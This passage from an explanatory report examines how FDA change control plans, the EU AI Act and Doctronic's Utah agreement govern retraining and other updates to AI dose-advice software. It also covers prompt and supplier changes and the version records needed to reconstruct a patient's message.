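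For Joan's software, the description might allow retraining on new patients with the same condition and the same kinds of readings. The protocol could require version 4 to make dangerous recommendations no more often than the original, both overall and among people over 80.

When version 4 is ready, the company checks whether the plan includes this change, whether the company followed the protocol, and whether the update met every pass mark. If so, it records its reasoning and releases the update without another FDA review. In the earlier example, version 4 failed for people over 80. The company couldn't drop the requirement for that age group and release the update under the plan. It would have to improve the model or, in most cases, apply to the FDA again.

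The company alone decides whether an update passes the comparison required for release, which is a regulatory decision as well as a technical one. The FDA can inspect the records later, but it doesn't check each update before patients receive it. A plan with vague passing criteria would therefore give patients little protection.

The guidance also covers generative AI and models that update themselves. FDA staff suggested firm limits on automatic changes but had no specific advice on generative models. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

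### Which changes to dose advice could fit

The FDA decides case by case, but its guidance suggests how it might treat some common changes:

| Change to a dose-advice system | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more patients with the same condition, drugs and types of reading | Plan | The FDA lists better performance after retraining as suitable |
| Accept readings from another brand of monitor | Plan | It is a new source of the same kind of data |
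| Improve advice for people over 80 using more of their records | Plan | The device was already authorised for them |
| Average four glucose readings instead of three | Plan | UpDoc's plan includes a change of this kind |
| Raise the highest dose the software can recommend | Probably a new application | An error could cause serious harm, and past records contain few such doses |
| Advise people with type 1 diabetes as well as type 2 | New application | It is a new group of patients |
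| Stop asking a clinician to set the dose limits | New application | It changes how the device is meant to work |

The first four changes qualify only if the company has described them in its plan. A spelling correction in a menu needs neither route because it wouldn't require an application.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company sells an AI imaging system together with a drug that makes cancerous tissue easier to see. The company may retrain the AI to work faster under its plan, but it needs a new application to use the AI with a different dosing regimen for the drug. The plan didn't include that change, which could significantly affect safety. Some dosing changes can be part of a plan, since UpDoc may adjust its default glucose range. But the more a change affects how much of a drug patients take, the harder it is to show in advance that testing will catch every serious problem.

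### Few plans and little experience with treatment

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers called the low use a possible missed opportunity, but it could also mean that many companies don't intend to change their models much.

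These figures don't show how many of the plans were for treatment software. UpDoc's plan is, but the changes it is known to allow are to settings and data sources, and the software's dosing logic must stay deterministic. The plan is therefore not a precedent for a model that learns from the results of its own dose advice.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better example of retraining. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under the product's authorised plan. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. Before releasing it, the developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

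This procedure would suit much of version 4's testing, but a diagnosis is easier to check than a dose. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, whatever the software concludes. To judge whether 10 mg was the right dose for Joan, we would need to know what would have happened on 5 mg, and no test set includes that information.

### Planned changes and continued learning in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach but in less detail. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system continues to learn after sale. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, lists a new operating system or software architecture among changes that may require a new assessment.

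Khan and Saeed point out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. Until there are agreed standards, they would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documents. Taken literally, this cautious reading could require a new assessment for an improvement the developer had planned from the start, although the Act seems to exempt such changes. A developer would be wise to agree on the limits with its *notified body*, the outside organisation that assesses the device.

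Unlike the FDA's three components, the EU AI Act deals with feedback loops directly. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. The wording fits a model that updates itself every night better than one that engineers retrain twice a year, but feedback loops can affect both. For the model that engineers retrain, the Act's rules on training data quality may offer more protection.

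Developers must also monitor and analyse how a high-risk system performs in practice throughout its life, and report serious incidents. In the United States, device makers have to report deaths and serious injuries, but the FDA's advice on monitoring AI for changes in its data comes from a 2025 draft guidance, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the European duties start in 2028, and the Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the Act, although the Commission had proposed exempting them from most of these duties.

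Device law adds a separate check on changes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes a plan to sort changes into those a company can make without telling its notified body, those it must report but can make without waiting for approval, and those that need approval first. Companies could also agree on a change control plan with the notified body. Baker McKenzie expects a delay before the proposal makes updates easier, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

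### What Doctronic's agreement leaves open

In the proposal included in its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to guidelines and safety settings. The agreement also bars the company from selling users' data or using it for advertising or "other commercial purposes", even after de-identification.

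These terms may conflict, because Doctronic can make money from a better renewal system. On a narrow reading, the ban covers uses unrelated to the service, such as selling records to an advertiser, and allows training for the pilot. On a broad reading, it also stops the company from using Utah patients' outcomes to improve a product that it sells elsewhere. The narrow reading fits the agreement as a whole better, because the promise to train on outcomes would otherwise mean very little. But it is still hard to say whether Doctronic may use a model trained on Utah's data in other states, or in its other services, such as the video visits with doctors that it sells for $39 each.

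The storage terms also leave it unclear whether Doctronic may keep patient data for training. It may keep the data only as long as clinically necessary for continuity of care and quality assurance, and training isn't mentioned, unless it counts as quality assurance. When a patient requests a renewal, the company must tell her exactly how it will use her data, and she must acknowledge this before continuing. The agreement doesn't offer patients a way to refuse the use of their data for training and still get their tablets, and a patient who has almost run out may feel unable to decline.

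The agreement also doesn't specify which outcomes Doctronic will use, who will approve a retrained model, what tests it must pass or when the company must restore the old one. Monthly reports must include agreement rates and complaints. They don't have to list model versions, though the state can ask for more information. Changes to the proposal need the state's written approval, but it is unclear whether a retrained model counts as a change or as part of the "continuous system optimization" that the proposal already promises.

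The most serious gap is in the three stages of review. If Doctronic retrains its model after physicians have approved 250 renewals, the agreement doesn't require the count to start again. A full restart after every small correction would discourage useful updates. A reasonable alternative would be to run the new version on all the earlier cases and have physicians review every decision that changed. This would be only a partial test, because the chatbot interviews patients, and a new version might ask questions whose answers aren't in the old transcripts. The state should therefore also require physicians to approve some new renewals before patients receive them.

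Utah seems aware of the general problem. The state's slides for the medical board list patient data use and consent among the risks people had raised, and lifelong monitoring of models as one possible way to regulate medical AI. The state could add an update procedure to the agreement without waiting for a new law.

### Changes without retraining

A company can change its software's advice without updating the model. Suppose an editor changes the blood pressure target in the company's guideline library from below 140/90 to below 130/80. Joan's average of 138/86 met the old target but not the new one. If the same is true for 3,000 of the service's 10,000 patients, the software could recommend stronger treatment to all of them in the next cycle. The new target may be right, but so many changes at once would overwhelm the clinicians who handle side effects and questions.

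Changing the instructions given to a language model, known as its *prompt*, can have similar effects. A manager who adds "keep messages short and reassuring" might cause the model to leave out the warning about swollen ankles. Such changes are especially risky because they take only a minute and look like ordinary text edits. A company should put any change that could alter treatment advice through the same checks as retraining, though a wording change may need only a few days of testing.

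An outside supplier can also change the model, since many medical products use a general language model that another company may retrain or withdraw. Khan and Saeed give the example of a patient triage service that starts to rank patients differently after its supplier retrains the model, although the service's own staff have changed nothing. They recommend testing the new model on dangerous cases and patient subgroups, telling the clinics that use it, and returning to the last validated version while the assessment continues.

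Rolling back works only if the old model is still available. The tests, silent running and two stages of limited release for version 4 would take about 14 weeks, assuming two weeks for the tests. If a supplier withdraws the old model after 60 days' notice, the service will lose it during the first limited release. The contract should guarantee access to a fixed version for longer than a full update takes. Otherwise, the service needs a simpler fallback, such as standard messages written by clinicians.

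Under the AI Act, a company that gives a general model a medical purpose takes on the developer's legal duties for the resulting system. The model's supplier must provide certain documents, but Khan and Saeed warn that some suppliers, particularly outside Europe, may not. They advise companies to make the documents a condition of purchase.

### Reconstructing a patient's message

Suppose Marcus was harmed by the message telling him to take 28 units of insulin instead of 20. To find the cause, investigators need to know what the whole system looked like when it sent the message:

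| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Readings as they stood at the time | His meter sent a wrong value and corrected it the next day |
| His doctor's instructions and dose limits | Somebody had entered a maximum of 80 units instead of 40 |
| Version of the dose calculator | An update had introduced an error |
| Versions of the language model and prompt | The calculator produced 20, but the model wrote 28 |
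| Version of the guideline library | The software used a rule meant for other patients |
| Result of each safety check | The check that compares the message with the order didn't run |

Each message needs a record of the versions that produced it, because two versions are in use during a limited release and the date alone can't distinguish them. FDA recommends that companies tell users about changes made under a plan, for example through a version history, but a public list can't show which version Marcus received.

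The company has to save the exact message and the result of each step when they are produced. If the software is run again later, the language model may write something different, and if the supplier has withdrawn the model, nobody can run it at all.

Keeping these records may also conflict with a patient's wish to have data deleted. If Joan withdraws from training, the company should stop using her record to build models, but it may still need to keep the messages that changed her treatment. The company could do both if it stored the training data separately from the treatment log.
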